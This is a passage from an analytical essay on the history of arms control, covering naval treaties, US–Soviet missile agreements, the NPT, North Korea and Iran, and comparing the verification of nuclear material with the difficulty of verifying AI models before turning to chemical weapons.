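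They test the idea on three sets of negotiations, beginning with Iraq after the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996, though it planned to revive them once sanctions ended. It still obstructed inspectors, which American officials took as a sign of guilt. The inspectors wanted to enter Saddam Hussein's palaces and question staff of the security office that had both hidden the weapons programmes and guarded his life. The United States was encouraging coups against Saddam, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. Captured recordings show Saddam and senior officials discussing whether the inspectors' demands would endanger the regime.

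The recordings are good evidence that the trade-off shaped Iraq's behaviour. Coe and Vaynman go further and argue that there would have been no war in 2003 without the trade-off. That is doubtful, because removing Saddam had been American policy since 1998, and full disclosure might not have saved the regime.

### The battleship treaties

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were all building battleships that they could hardly afford. In February 1922 they signed the Washington Naval Treaty with France and Italy. It limited the total tonnage of capital ships (battleships and the faster battlecruisers) to 525,000 tons each for the United States and Britain, 315,000 for Japan, and 175,000 each for France and Italy. No new capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons, and with a few exceptions the five countries agreed to start none for ten years. They scrapped or cancelled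 dozens of ships.

The treaty had no inspectors, but a battleship took years to build, usually in an open shipyard, so the British Admiralty expected to hear of any new one before long. Spies could not detect a ship that was slightly over the weight limit, but the Admiralty thought small excesses hardly mattered.

The same governments also discussed limits on armies and aircraft but agreed on none. Aircraft were the dual-use technology of the day, since a factory could switch from airliners to bombers, and American officials ruled out direct limits because they could not tell military from civilian industry. France wanted inspections. Britain refused, partly because its stocks of war material had run so low that inspectors would have revealed its weakness to everyone, including the French, whom it had promised to defend. Coe and Vaynman use this contrast as their second test, probably their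 best, because the same governments at the same conferences limited only what they could watch from outside.

The Washington Naval Treaty stopped the race in battleships for over a decade. Some of the competition moved to cruisers, because the treaty limited their size but not their number. The London Naval Treaty of 1930 then limited their total tonnage too. Japan's naval leaders increasingly resented their smaller share. In December 1934 Japan gave notice that it was leaving the Washington treaty, and the limits lapsed at the end of 1936.

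The naval treaties restrained Japan's battleship building for 14 years, though they restrained its cruisers less. Japan did cheat, and several of its heavy cruisers exceeded the 10,000-ton limit by a thousand tons or more. But it began the *Yamato*, a battleship of over 60,000 tons, in 1937, after the limits had lapsed. *Enduring Arms Control Myths* (Dodge, 2026), a paper for the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, claims that Japan and Germany built well beyond the tonnage that the Washington agreements allowed and suffered little for it. That is misleading, both because of Japan's record on battleships and because Germany never signed the Washington treaty.

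The United States kept to the treaties and for years built fewer cruisers than they allowed. It had also promised not to strengthen its bases in the Philippines and Guam, which Japan captured soon after entering the Second World War. That promise was a real disadvantage, but the treaties are hard to blame for the weakness of the American fleet, because Congress would not pay for all the ships they permitted. Without the treaties, Japan would have built more ships too.

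### From the Baruch Plan to SALT

In June 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs, the American delegate Bernard Baruch presented a plan to the United Nations. An international authority would own or control all dangerous atomic work and inspect freely, and no country could veto punishment for violations. The United States would give up its bombs once the system was working. The Soviet Union wanted the Americans to destroy their bombs first and discuss inspections afterwards. The two sides did not agree on the order, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

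The American and Soviet governments both understood early that inspections involved a trade-off. A 1951 CIA report warned that more thorough inspections would reveal more about the Soviet Union but also give away more American secrets. For the next two decades, the Americans usually demanded inspectors and the Soviets usually refused. The Americans sometimes proposed inspections they would not have accepted themselves, because they were confident the Soviets would refuse.

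| Agreement | What it limited | How the parties checked it | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| SALT I interim agreement, 1972 | Launchers for long-range missiles, at roughly existing numbers | Satellites | Expired in 1977, but both sides went on observing it |
| ABM Treaty, 1972 | Missile defences, to two sites each and later one | Satellites | The United States withdrew in 2002 |
| SALT II, 1979 | Missile launchers and bombers, to 2,400 each and later 2,250 | Satellites | Never took legal effect; Reagan abandoned it in 1986 |
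| INF Treaty, 1987 | All ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500–5,500 km | Inspectors until 2001, and satellites | The United States withdrew in 2019 |
| START I, 1991 | 6,000 warheads on 1,600 missiles and bombers each | Inspectors and satellites | Expired in 2009 |
| Moscow Treaty, 2002 | 1,700–2,200 deployed warheads each | No checks of its own | New START replaced it in 2011 |
| New START, 2010 | 1,550 deployed warheads on 700 missiles and bombers each | Up to 18 inspections a year, and satellites | Expired in February 2026 |

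In the appendix to their article, Coe and Vaynman compare the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I) with a 1964 American proposal to freeze both sides' missiles, bombers and missile defences. The earlier plan depended on inspectors, and it failed. By 1972 satellites could count missile silos and submarines well enough for the Americans to drop their demand for inspectors. The negotiators also switched from limiting missiles to limiting launchers, because a satellite can detect a silo but not a missile in a warehouse.

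The comparison supports the model less firmly than Coe and Vaynman suggest. American spy satellites were already taking pictures in 1960, so their arrival can't explain why the second attempt succeeded. Better pictures could explain it, but so could the change in the Soviet Union's position. It was well behind in 1964, when a freeze would have kept it there, and had caught up by 1972.

SALT I halted the growth in launchers but not in warheads, which satellites could not count. The United States and the Soviet Union fitted several warheads to each missile and added thousands during the 1970s without breaking the agreement.

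The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty limited defences against long-range missiles. Its supporters reasoned that if one country could shoot down the other's missiles, the other would build more, and in a crisis each might be tempted to strike first. The Soviet Union broke the treaty by building a large radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. The United States spotted it by satellite in 1983, before it was working, and in 1989 the Soviets admitted the violation and agreed to tear it down.

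The United States gave up little under this treaty at first. It built the one defensive site it was allowed, in North Dakota, and shut it in 1976 after a few months of operation because Congress thought it a waste of money. In 2002 President George W. Bush withdrew the country from the treaty to build defences against states such as North Korea and Iran, which had never signed it.

### Inspectors at the factory gate

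The negotiators of the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty could not rely on satellites to verify compliance, because the main missile at issue, the Soviet SS-20, travelled on a truck and could move at night. In the early 1980s the Americans demanded inspections "anytime, anywhere". The Soviets refused, and American officials gradually realised that the same terms would let Soviet inspectors visit the factories that made stealth aircraft. They nicknamed the idea the "Fruit Loops" proposal, because it would also have let the Soviets inspect a Kellogg's cereal plant. The CIA suggested having no on-site inspections.

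The two sides settled on more limited inspections, with a permanent watch at the gate of one factory in each country. The Soviet factory made the SS-25, which the treaty allowed but whose first stage was identical to the SS-20's, so American engineers built an X-ray scanner that measured the second stage inside its closed container and revealed little else. The Soviets watched closely for any sign that the scanner was revealing more than that, and later complained that its images were a few centimetres too large.

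Opinions about inspections also changed in Moscow. Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, the head of the general staff, objected in 1986 that inspectors of conventional forces in Europe would "see all that shame", meaning the disorder in Soviet divisions. Mikhail Gorbachev and other political leaders decided that inspections would embarrass the generals more than they would endanger the country.

Coe and Vaynman count the treaty as a success for their model, because a deal followed once both sides thought inspections were safe enough. The scanner fits the model well. Moscow's change of mind is weaker evidence, because a new leader who wanted an agreement would also have had reason to play down the risks.

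By 1991 the United States and the Soviet Union had destroyed 2,692 missiles under the INF Treaty, 1,846 of them Soviet. Inspections ended in 2001, as the treaty provided. The United States accused Russia in 2014 of testing a banned cruise missile, and withdrew from the treaty in 2019. President Trump also complained that China, which had not signed, was free to build such missiles.

### The end of New START

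START I (the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty) assigned a fixed number of warheads to each type of missile, so counting the missiles gave the maximum number of warheads. New START limited the actual number of warheads, and inspectors checked how many a chosen missile carried. The United States and Russia both met its limits by the February 2018 deadline, according to NTI (2021), an American non-profit that works on nuclear risks. In March 2022 Russia had 1,474 deployed warheads, 76 below its limit, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces Under New START*.

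Inspections under New START stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. In February 2023, a year after invading Ukraine, Russia suspended its part in the treaty, though it promised to respect the limits. The United States could still count launchers fairly well by satellite, but not the warheads on each one. The State Department (2025) had not caught Russia exceeding the limit of 1,550 warheads, but reported that it could not determine whether Russia had stayed within it throughout 2024.

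In September 2025 Vladimir Putin offered to observe New START's limits for another year if the United States did the same. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026 without an American reply, as Liang (2026) reported in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*. Hours later, according to DW, Trump rejected the offer, called the treaty "badly negotiated" and "grossly violated", and asked for a new one. The administration wanted China included.

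Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. They set no timetable and announced no talks on limits, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Daryl Kimball, head of the Arms Control Association, complained in its editorial *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) that the five established nuclear powers had held such a dialogue since 2010 without tangible results.

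It is hard to show that New START left the United States worse off. Both countries had the same limits, and a Russian excess of 50 or 100 warheads would hardly have changed what either could do to the other. A better objection is that China, which the treaty did not bind, was building up its forces, and an agreement between two countries can lose its appeal when a third one arms, even if it works as intended.

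### Whether only equals can agree

Great powers need not be equal to agree on arms limits, although people who doubt that rivals will accept limits often say that such powers agree only when they are equal or when one of them knows it cannot win the race. The Washington treaty gave Japan three-fifths of the American tonnage. In *The Purposes of Arms Control*, Maurer (2018) says the United States and Britain imposed this ratio, and argues that states often use arms control to preserve an advantage. Under the INF Treaty, the Soviet Union destroyed more than twice as many missiles as the United States. Even SALT I, which people remember as a deal between equals, allowed the Soviets 1,618 land-based launchers and the Americans 1,054. The Americans accepted this partly because they had more bombers and warheads.

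Coe and Vaynman's condition also doesn't require equality, only a benefit for the two sides to share and a good enough chance of detecting cheating.

The second half of the claim holds up better. Japan accepted the smaller share because the United States could outbuild it several times over, and because weak American bases in the western Pacific would make it hard for the American fleet to fight near Japan. American codebreakers had read Tokyo's instructions and knew that it would settle for six ships to America's ten. The Soviet Union was even further behind in 1946, when it had no bomb, but it expected to build one soon and refused Baruch's terms. Whether the weaker side expects to catch up may therefore matter most. The stronger side also needs a reason to stop, and in 1922 the Americans could have won the race but did not want to pay for it.

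China's nuclear policy fits this pattern so far. It has over 600 warheads, while the United States and Russia have more than 5,000 each, so it has less reason to accept limits, as AP noted in *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026). China has traditionally refused to negotiate until the other two make deep cuts. Xi's statement before the Shenzhen meeting did not repeat that condition, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). Trump said that the Chinese had asked whether he would give up 2,000 weapons in return for a halt, which suggests that China would accept limits in exchange for very large US cuts.

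### The sceptics and their critics

The strategist Colin Gray argued in *House of Cards: Why Arms Control Must Fail* (1992) that arms control is either impossible or unimportant. In his view, states need it most when they are hostile, but hostile states will not give up weapons that serve their aims, and states friendly enough to agree no longer need an agreement.

Dodge builds on Gray and adds that the process does harm, because democracies obey treaties to the letter while authoritarian rivals cheat when it suits them and use negotiations to block the American weapons they fear most. Leaders who have staked their reputations on a treaty are also slow to admit that the other side is breaking it. Dodge concludes that the United States would probably be safer without such treaties, at least as it has usually negotiated them, and wants every negotiating team to have a group of critics who look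 for these mistakes.

The historical evidence is mixed. Dodge is right that American restraint on missile defence did not stop the Soviet Union from building more warheads in the 1970s. But SALT I allowed those warheads, and the United States had been the first to fit several to each missile. The ABM Treaty restricted the testing and deployment of missile defences, and American research continued throughout, though Dodge says the treaty prohibited it.

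Dodge also argues that no adversary reciprocated when the United States made unilateral cuts after the Cold War. But in the Cold War's last months, Moscow largely matched a unilateral American cut. In September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw thousands of short-range nuclear weapons, without a treaty or inspections, and Gorbachev announced similar steps eight days later. American officials later complained that Russia had not carried out all of them.

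Gray's argument is harder to test, because anyone can take an agreement as proof that relations had already improved. Vaynman's *Enemies in Agreement* (2026) suggests a better way to think about timing. It counts about 225 arms control agreements since 1713 and argues that they become more likely when political upheaval in one country makes its rival less sure what to expect. The rival can still see that country as an enemy, as long as it is no longer sure that the country would cheat.

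Suppose a deal with inspections gains a state 4 points if its rival is honest and loses it 2 if the rival cheats. If the state is 90% sure its rival will cheat, it expects to lose 1.4 points, so it refuses. If political changes lower that figure to 50%, it expects to gain 1 point. Without inspections, the state might lose 6 points if its rival cheats, and at 50% the same deal would lose it 1 point on average. This is why Vaynman expects suspicious rivals to risk a deal during periods of political change, but only with intrusive monitoring. States that had trusted each other and have begun to doubt will instead want a formal agreement with light monitoring, as a hedge.

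Vaynman opens with the example of the INF Treaty. In late 1986 Gorbachev's advisers tried to interpret Reagan's political troubles after the Iran–Contra scandal, over secret arms sales to Iran. In September 1987 Reagan's advisers were still arguing over whether the new Soviet leaders really meant to limit their weapons. A follower of Gray could reply that the Cold War was already winding down, but the people involved did not know that at the time, which is why they insisted on inspectors.

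Vaynman's book explains when rivals agree but deliberately leaves aside whether agreements are worth having, so it answers only half of Gray's argument. *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy* (Egel and Vaynman 2021) deals more directly with cheating, pointing out that the ABM Treaty survived the Soviet violation and that Soviet cheating on that treaty and on SALT II did not prevent the INF Treaty and START I. However, Reagan cited Soviet violations when he abandoned SALT II in 1986. Egel and Vaynman argue that a violation does not always make a treaty worthless, since monitoring may still reveal things that a state could not easily learn otherwise.

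The later history of the INF Treaty is the sceptics' best evidence. The United States kept to the ban for five years after accusing Russia of breaking it, while Russia deployed the forbidden missile. But the treaty did not cover missiles on ships, submarines and aircraft, and the United States had plenty of these. Russia therefore gained much less from the violation than it would have if only the banned missiles could have hit the same targets.

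## The spread of nuclear weapons, with North Korea and Iran

The treaties on battleships and missiles limited weapons that a few great powers already had. Under the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which took effect in March 1970, nearly every other country forgoes nuclear weapons. The treaty is also the longest-running test of whether an agreement can restrain weaker states such as North Korea and Iran.

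### The bargain and the inspections

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) recognises five nuclear-weapon states: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. Each had exploded a nuclear device before 1967. All other members promise never to make or acquire one, and to let inspectors check their civilian nuclear work. In exchange they may develop nuclear power and buy the technology for it, and the five promise to negotiate in good faith on disarmament. A member can leave on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have put its supreme interests at risk.

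More than 190 countries have signed the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty, according to *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, a review of the debate by CSIS, an American think tank. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined.

Inspections are feasible because a bomb needs one of two rare materials, highly enriched uranium or plutonium. Natural uranium contains only 0.7% uranium-235, the form that can sustain a chain reaction. Most power stations need uranium enriched to 3–5%, and bombs usually need about 90%. Enrichment plants reach these levels by spinning uranium gas through long chains of centrifuges. Plutonium forms in a reactor's fuel, and a chemical plant must then extract it.

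Each country declares its nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a body linked to the United Nations. Inspectors weigh and sample the material, seal the containers and install cameras. They aim to notice if enough material for one bomb goes missing. The agency puts that amount at 25 kg for weapons-grade uranium.

Until the 1990s, inspectors mostly checked that these declarations were correct and had little means of checking that they were complete. After the Gulf War of 1991, they learned that Iraq had hidden a large bomb programme, some of it next to buildings they had been visiting. In response, the IAEA drew up the Additional Protocol of 1997, which gives inspectors more information and access to undeclared places. CSIS counts 133 countries that have adopted it, but notes that the IAEA largely missed a reactor in Syria that Israel bombed in 2007.

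The IAEA can report a violation to the UN Security Council but cannot punish it. Governments have to do that themselves, with sanctions or force.

### Kennedy's forecast and the nine nuclear states

In March 1963 President Kennedy warned that "15 or 20 or 25 nations" might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Four countries had them then: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and France. Only five more have them today. The warhead estimates below come from *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), a chapter in the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's yearbook.

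| Country | First test | Position under the NPT | Warheads, January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 1964 | Recognised nuclear state, joined in 1992 | About 620 |
| Israel | None confirmed; probably had a bomb by 1967 | Never joined | About 90 |
| India | 1974 | Never joined | About 190 |
| Pakistan | 1998 | Never joined | About 170 |
| North Korea | 2006 | Joined in 1985, left in 2003 | About 60 |

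Many more countries could have built the bomb than did. Over 30 have explored the idea, and dozens have the money and the skills. South Africa built six bombs and dismantled them around 1990. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine gave up the Soviet weapons they had inherited.

Kennedy's figure is a poor baseline, because he was warning of a danger rather than making a prediction, and he wanted support for a ban on nuclear tests. But many countries that could have built nuclear weapons chose not to, which refutes the belief that states build whatever they can, though it doesn't show that the treaty was the reason.

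### Whether the treaty made the difference

Sceptics argue that the countries that join the treaty are the ones with no interest in the bomb. If so, members would pursue it less often than non-members even if the treaty had no effect.

For example, suppose there are 100 countries and a treaty that has no effect. Eighty don't want the bomb, and all of them join. The other 20 would each work on a bomb in one year out of ten, and five of them join too. Members then work on a bomb in about 0.6% of years and non-members in 10%, although the treaty hasn't changed any country's behaviour.

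The political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to remove this distortion in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016). According to CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, they used data for 1970–2000, with one observation per country per year. They first estimated how likely each country was to have ratified the NPT, given its characteristics and circumstances, to measure its prior willingness to join. Then they matched observations of members with observations of non-members that were very similar in these respects, and ran a regression on the matched sample to compare how often the two groups pursued nuclear weapons.

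A country outside the treaty had an estimated 6.65% chance of pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year, nearly six times the 1.14% chance for a country inside it.

Earlier results were less clear. Of the 13 statistical studies Fuhrmann and Lupu counted, six found that the treaty was associated with less proliferation, and seven found mixed results or no significant relationship.

Matching works only if researchers can measure what makes countries differ, and a government that wants a bomb has strong reason to hide that intention. Two countries may look alike in the data even though one secretly means to build a weapon and stays out of the treaty for that reason. CSIS reports that such hidden differences would have to be quite large to reverse the finding. Few countries have had weapons programmes, and historians disagree about when some of them began, so reclassifying a handful of cases can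 change the result of a study like this.

The question may never have a clean statistical answer, because nobody can assign countries to the treaty at random. But the sceptics also assume that a country's wishes stay fixed. CSIS describes countries that join under one government and later get another that wants the bomb. The new leaders would have to expel the inspectors, which would reveal their plans, so the treaty can restrain such a country even though it joined willingly.

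Pressure from the great powers probably did much to limit the spread of nuclear weapons. Coe and Vaynman argued in 2015 that the United States and the Soviet Union colluded to keep these weapons from their own allies as well as from others. In *Stopping the Bomb* (2018), the political scientist Nicholas Miller emphasises American sanctions. He argues that they look ineffective because countries that depend on the United States usually abandon their weapons programmes when threatened with sanctions, or never start them. The United States ends up imposing sanctions on the countries that go ahead, which are those with the least to lose. If Miller is right, North Korea and Iran are unrepresentative, and people who judge efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons by these two cases will underrate how well those efforts have worked.

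Fatalism can encourage the spread of nuclear weapons, because a government that believes everybody will build the bomb has a stronger reason to build one too. Kaplow's *Signing Away the Bomb* (2022) finds that NPT members become more likely to comply as time passes with few violations, and more likely to cheat when they see widespread cheating.

### North Korea and the Agreed Framework

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 but did not allow inspections under the treaty until 1992. The inspectors took samples at the Yongbyon nuclear complex and concluded that North Korea had extracted plutonium more often than it admitted. When they asked to see two waste sites, the government announced that it would leave the treaty, then suspended its withdrawal a day before it was due to take effect. In 1994 North Korean engineers unloaded the reactor's fuel, which contained enough plutonium for several bombs,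 and the Clinton administration considered attacking Yongbyon.

Instead the two countries signed the Agreed Framework in October 1994. North Korea shut down its reactor and its plutonium extraction plant and stopped building two larger reactors, while inspectors stayed to monitor the freeze. The United States promised to arrange for two reactors less suited to making bombs to be built, with a target date of 2003, and to supply 500,000 tons of fuel oil a year until the first was ready.

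The freeze lasted eight years. According to American estimates, the larger reactors could have produced enough plutonium for around 30 bombs a year, and North Korea never finished them. But the fuel oil often arrived late, and builders poured the first concrete for the promised reactors only in 2002. Meanwhile, North Korea had secretly begun acquiring uranium enrichment equipment with help from the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan.

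American officials confronted North Korea about this in October 2002. John Bolton, then at the State Department, later wrote that the intelligence was the "hammer" he had been looking for to shatter the Agreed Framework. The United States and its partners stopped the oil shipments. North Korea expelled the inspectors in December, withdrew from the NPT in January 2003, and then extracted plutonium from the fuel the inspectors had been guarding. It tested its first bomb on 9 October 2006.

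The Agreed Framework restrained the North Korean nuclear work that outsiders could observe. Satellites can detect the heat from a working reactor, but centrifuges fit in an ordinary-looking building. Bolton and other critics thought it foolish to keep paying a government that was cheating. Defenders of the framework reply that the uranium programme was still years from producing a bomb, while the plutonium was available within months. The defenders' case is stronger, because the 2006 bomb used plutonium, and the freeze had probably kept most of that plutonium out of North Korea's reach.

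CSIS points out that no country has produced nuclear weapons while subject to the NPT and its inspections. This is true of North Korea only in a narrow sense, because it extracted its first plutonium as a member of the treaty, before inspections began. Inspections later exposed the extraction, but American intelligence agencies thought in the 1990s that the country might already have enough plutonium for one or two bombs.

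Later deals also broke down. Trump met Kim Jong Un three times in 2018 and 2019 without securing any limits on North Korea's arsenal. Kristensen and Korda estimate that the country now has about 60 assembled warheads and enough material for at least 90. In August 2026 Trump put the number at 57, and the next day South Korea's defence minister, Ahn Gyu-back, told parliament that estimates typically ranged from 80 to 120. Ahn later said this range came from a private institute, according to IANS's *North Korea typically estimated to have 80-120 nuclear weapons* (2026).

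Kim has shown no interest in giving up his nuclear weapons. In November 2026 he ignored Trump's latest offer to meet, and days later he toured plants that make nuclear material and called for more weapons (PBS News 2026, *North Korea's Kim vows to build more nuclear weapons*). Edward Howell, who has written a book on North Korea and its partners, expects Kim to talk only if the United States accepts North Korea as a nuclear state (Cole 2026, *Why the fourth Trump and Kim Jong Un summit keeps not happening*).

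### Whether North Korea's neighbours followed

Restraint does not always fail when a rival arms. Twenty years after North Korea's first nuclear test in 2006, neither South Korea nor Japan has built the bomb, and no other country has tested a first nuclear weapon.

South Korea and Japan could certainly build nuclear weapons. South Korea had a secret weapons programme in the 1970s, until the United States threatened to end its support. Japan has nearly nine tonnes of separated plutonium on its own soil, from its civilian nuclear industry. The IAEA counts 8 kg as enough for one bomb, so this would be enough for about a thousand. Japanese officials secretly studied whether to build nuclear weapons after China's first test in 1964 and decided against it.

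South Korea's restraint is under more strain. Polls regularly find that about 70% or more of South Koreans want their country to have its own nuclear weapons, and President Yoon Suk Yeol mentioned the possibility in January 2023. Three months later the United States promised to consult South Korea more closely about nuclear planning, and Yoon reaffirmed the country's commitment to the NPT. In August 2026 Ahn repeated that the government had no plan to develop nuclear weapons, according to Yonhap's *N. Korea typically estimated to have 80-120 nuclear weapons* (2026).

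The United States, however, has promised to defend both countries, with nuclear weapons if necessary, and keeps tens of thousands of troops in each. Their example shows that a state can forgo a weapon its rival is building if an ally that has the weapon protects it. The United States has no stronger ally to protect it, so their example is much weaker evidence about what a major power can do.

Forgoing nuclear weapons does not seem to have left South Korea worse off. In 2010 North Korea shelled a South Korean island and, according to an international investigation, sank a South Korean warship. The two attacks killed 50 people. Nuclear weapons might have deterred North Korea, but India and Pakistan both have them and still fought in May 2025, when Indian strikes hit Pakistani bases thought to have nuclear missions. By building a bomb, South Korea would also have risked facing sanctions and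 losing its American alliance and the fuel for its nuclear power stations.

Ukraine is a much harder case for supporters of restraint. It inherited about 1,900 long-range Soviet warheads and handed them over to Russia by 1996, in return for assurances that Russia, the United States and Britain would respect its borders. Moscow had kept control of the launch codes, and Ukraine would have needed years and a great deal of money to gain control of the weapons, perhaps under attack or sanctions. Still, the political scientist John Mearsheimer argued in 1993 that Ukraine should keep a nuclear deterrent against Russian attack. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and invaded the rest of the country in 2022.

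### The Iran deal and its collapse

Iran joined the NPT in 1970. In 2002 an opposition group revealed that Iran was secretly building an enrichment plant at Natanz, and in 2009 Western leaders exposed another inside a mountain at Fordow. Iran has always denied wanting a bomb, but the IAEA concluded in 2015 that Iran had run a coordinated weapons effort until 2003.

In July 2015, Iran agreed to the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action with the United States and five other powers, accepting limits on its nuclear program in return for relief from sanctions. Iran cut its installed centrifuges from about 19,000 to about 6,000, and for ten years it could use only 5,060 of them to enrich uranium. For 15 years it could enrich to no more than 3.67% and keep no more than 300 kg of enriched uranium gas. It also shipped about 11 tonnes of enriched uranium out of the country.

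These limits were meant to lengthen breakout, the time Iran would need to make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb, from two or three months to at least a year. Inspectors had daily access to the enrichment plants. They also monitored the workshops that made centrifuges and the mills that processed uranium ore, so a secret plant would have needed a hidden supply of centrifuges and uranium. If Iran refused inspectors entry to a suspicious site, a set procedure would settle the dispute within 24 days.

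Trump withdrew the United States from the deal in May 2018 and brought back sanctions, although the IAEA had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the deal's main limits. Iran stayed within the uranium limits for about another year and then broke them step by step.

| Date | Highest enrichment | What inspectors could see |
|---|---|---|
| January 2016 | 3.67% | Enrichment plants, centrifuge workshops and ore mills |
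| July 2019 | 4.5% | The same |
| January 2021 | 20% | The same, until Iran ended the extra access in February |
| April 2021 | 60% | Mainly declared nuclear sites |
| June 2025 | 60%, with a stock of about 440 kg | Declared nuclear sites, until the bombing |
| November 2026 | Unknown | None of the sites bombed in 2025 |

Enrichment gets easier as it goes on, because there is less unwanted uranium left to remove. Enriching natural uranium to 20% uranium-235 takes about nine-tenths of the work needed for a bomb, and enriching it to 60% takes about 99%. In early 2023 a senior Pentagon official said Iran could produce enough material for one bomb in about 12 days. By June 2025 Iran's stock of 60% enriched uranium contained roughly 265 kg of uranium-235, enough for ten bombs by the IAEA's measure if Iran enriched it further.

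On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its obligations, and Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit it the next day, but Israel began bombing that morning, and the United States joined nine days later. The attacks destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be working. The IAEA has still not seen the new one and does not know exactly where it is, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

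The larger war that began on 28 February 2026 further reduced inspectors' access. In September the IAEA's head, Rafael Grossi, said they had had almost no access to Iran's nuclear facilities for six months (Israel National News, 2026). In the following quarter they inspected only the Bushehr power station. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reported that the highly enriched uranium remained unaccounted for. On 7 December Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, said that there were no inspectors in the country, the leadership had not authorised talks, and Iranian experts could rebuild the damaged sites (Press TV, *IAEA has no inspectors in Iran; Leader has not authorized talks*, 2026).

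### What each side draws from Iran

Supporters of the nuclear deal argue that Iran kept to it for as long as the United States did, and for a year longer. Iran raised its uranium enrichment from 3.67% to 60% only after the United States withdrew. In their view, the major power broke the agreement while its rival was keeping it, so the case is evidence against the claim that treaties fail because adversaries cheat.

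Opponents reply that the deal only postponed the problem. The limit on centrifuges would have started to loosen after ten years and the cap on enrichment would have ended after 15, leaving Iran with a legal industry, better machines and the money from sanctions relief. In 2018 Israel obtained Iranian files showing that the government had kept its earlier weapons research, which critics took as a sign that it meant to resume the work later. They also point out that Iran's biggest breaches of the deal's limits came in 2021, when President Biden was offering to return to it. Iran began enriching uranium to 60% days after sabotage at Natanz that it blamed on Israel.

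The expiry dates in the Iran deal were a weakness, but the United States brought the danger forward by years when it left in 2018. It had given up sanctions under the deal, not weapons, and it restored those sanctions within six months of leaving. It would therefore have lost little by waiting to see whether Iran cheated.

The bombing is harder to judge. It wrecked plants that had taken decades to build, and Iran is not known to have a bomb. But in early June 2025 inspectors knew how much enriched uranium Iran had and where nearly all of it was, and they have since lost track of it. If Iran has another working enrichment plant, perhaps at Isfahan, outsiders might not learn of a breakout in time to stop it.

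Other governments may conclude that restraint is dangerous, a lesson that worries both sides. Libya gave up its nuclear programme in 2003, and eight years later NATO aircraft helped rebels to overthrow Muammar Gaddafi. North Korean officials said at the time that Libya had been wrong to disarm. The United States attacked Iran, which had stopped short of building a bomb, twice in nine months, while Trump keeps asking for a meeting with Kim, whose country has built one. Geography explains part of the difference, because North Korea could devastate Seoul with ordinary artillery. But a government that fears an American attack could still reasonably draw that lesson, which makes the argument against restraint partly self-fulfilling.

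### Why bombs are a poor model for AI

The leading powers never accepted the restraint they asked of others under the NPT. The world's stock of nuclear weapons grew from about 38,000 in 1970 to about 70,000 in 1986. It has since fallen to 12,187, but Kristensen and Korda report that all nine nuclear states strengthened their arsenals in 2025. The treaty therefore has most states forgo nuclear weapons while a few keep theirs and try to stop others from getting them. A government that copied it for AI could go on building as fast as it liked while trying to deny the technology to everyone else.

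Whether such an unequal arrangement can last is disputed. According to Scheinman (2021), NPT members disagree about whether the nuclear powers' slow progress on disarmament shows bad faith, and whether it affects other countries' decisions about nuclear weapons. *A subtle call to greatness* argues that the United States was dominant enough after the Cold War to secure the indefinite extension, in 1995, of a treaty that many considered unjust. No country has comparable dominance now, so a similar bargain over AI would be harder to impose.

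Nuclear materials are also easier to monitor than AI models. A nuclear bomb requires enriched uranium or plutonium, which are made in large, specialised plants and leave detectable traces. When inspectors found particles of highly enriched uranium in Iran in 2003, laboratories matched most of them to second-hand equipment from Pakistan. A trained AI model is a computer file and leaves no such particles. A thief can copy it and leave the original in place, so stocktaking would not reveal the theft. The specialised chips that run the model are easier to track than the file.

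Inspectors can also measure how far uranium has been enriched, which helps them tell peaceful use from military use. Uranium enriched to 4% suits a power station and uranium enriched to 90% suits a bomb, though 60% is ambiguous. No similar measurement separates an AI model that plans deliveries from one that plans air strikes. Few civilian businesses need weapons-grade uranium, so banning it does almost no harm to the economy. In the terms used earlier, bomb fuel is much more distinguishable than AI and far less integrated.

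A violation is less serious for AI than for nuclear weapons because most military software loses its value much faster, as opponents adapt and better versions appear. A bomb of 1945 design would still destroy a city, so a country that arrives decades late can deter a superpower with a few dozen weapons. A weak state that breaks the rules with an AI model several years old may gain little against a major power, though it could seriously harm people with poorer defences.

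## Chemical weapons

Chemical weapons are closer to AI than nuclear weapons are in their overlap with civilian industry. The factories that could make poison gas also make plastics, pesticides and medicines, whereas weapons-grade uranium has few civilian uses. Governments began to ban chemical weapons unusually early, in 1899, before any army had used gas on a large scale.

### From The Hague to the trenches

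At a peace conference in The Hague in 1899, most of the great powers promised not to use projectiles whose sole purpose was to spread poisonous gas. The American delegate, Captain Alfred Mahan, refused. He argued that nobody had yet built such a shell, and that gas might be no crueller than a torpedo, which could drown a whole crew at night.

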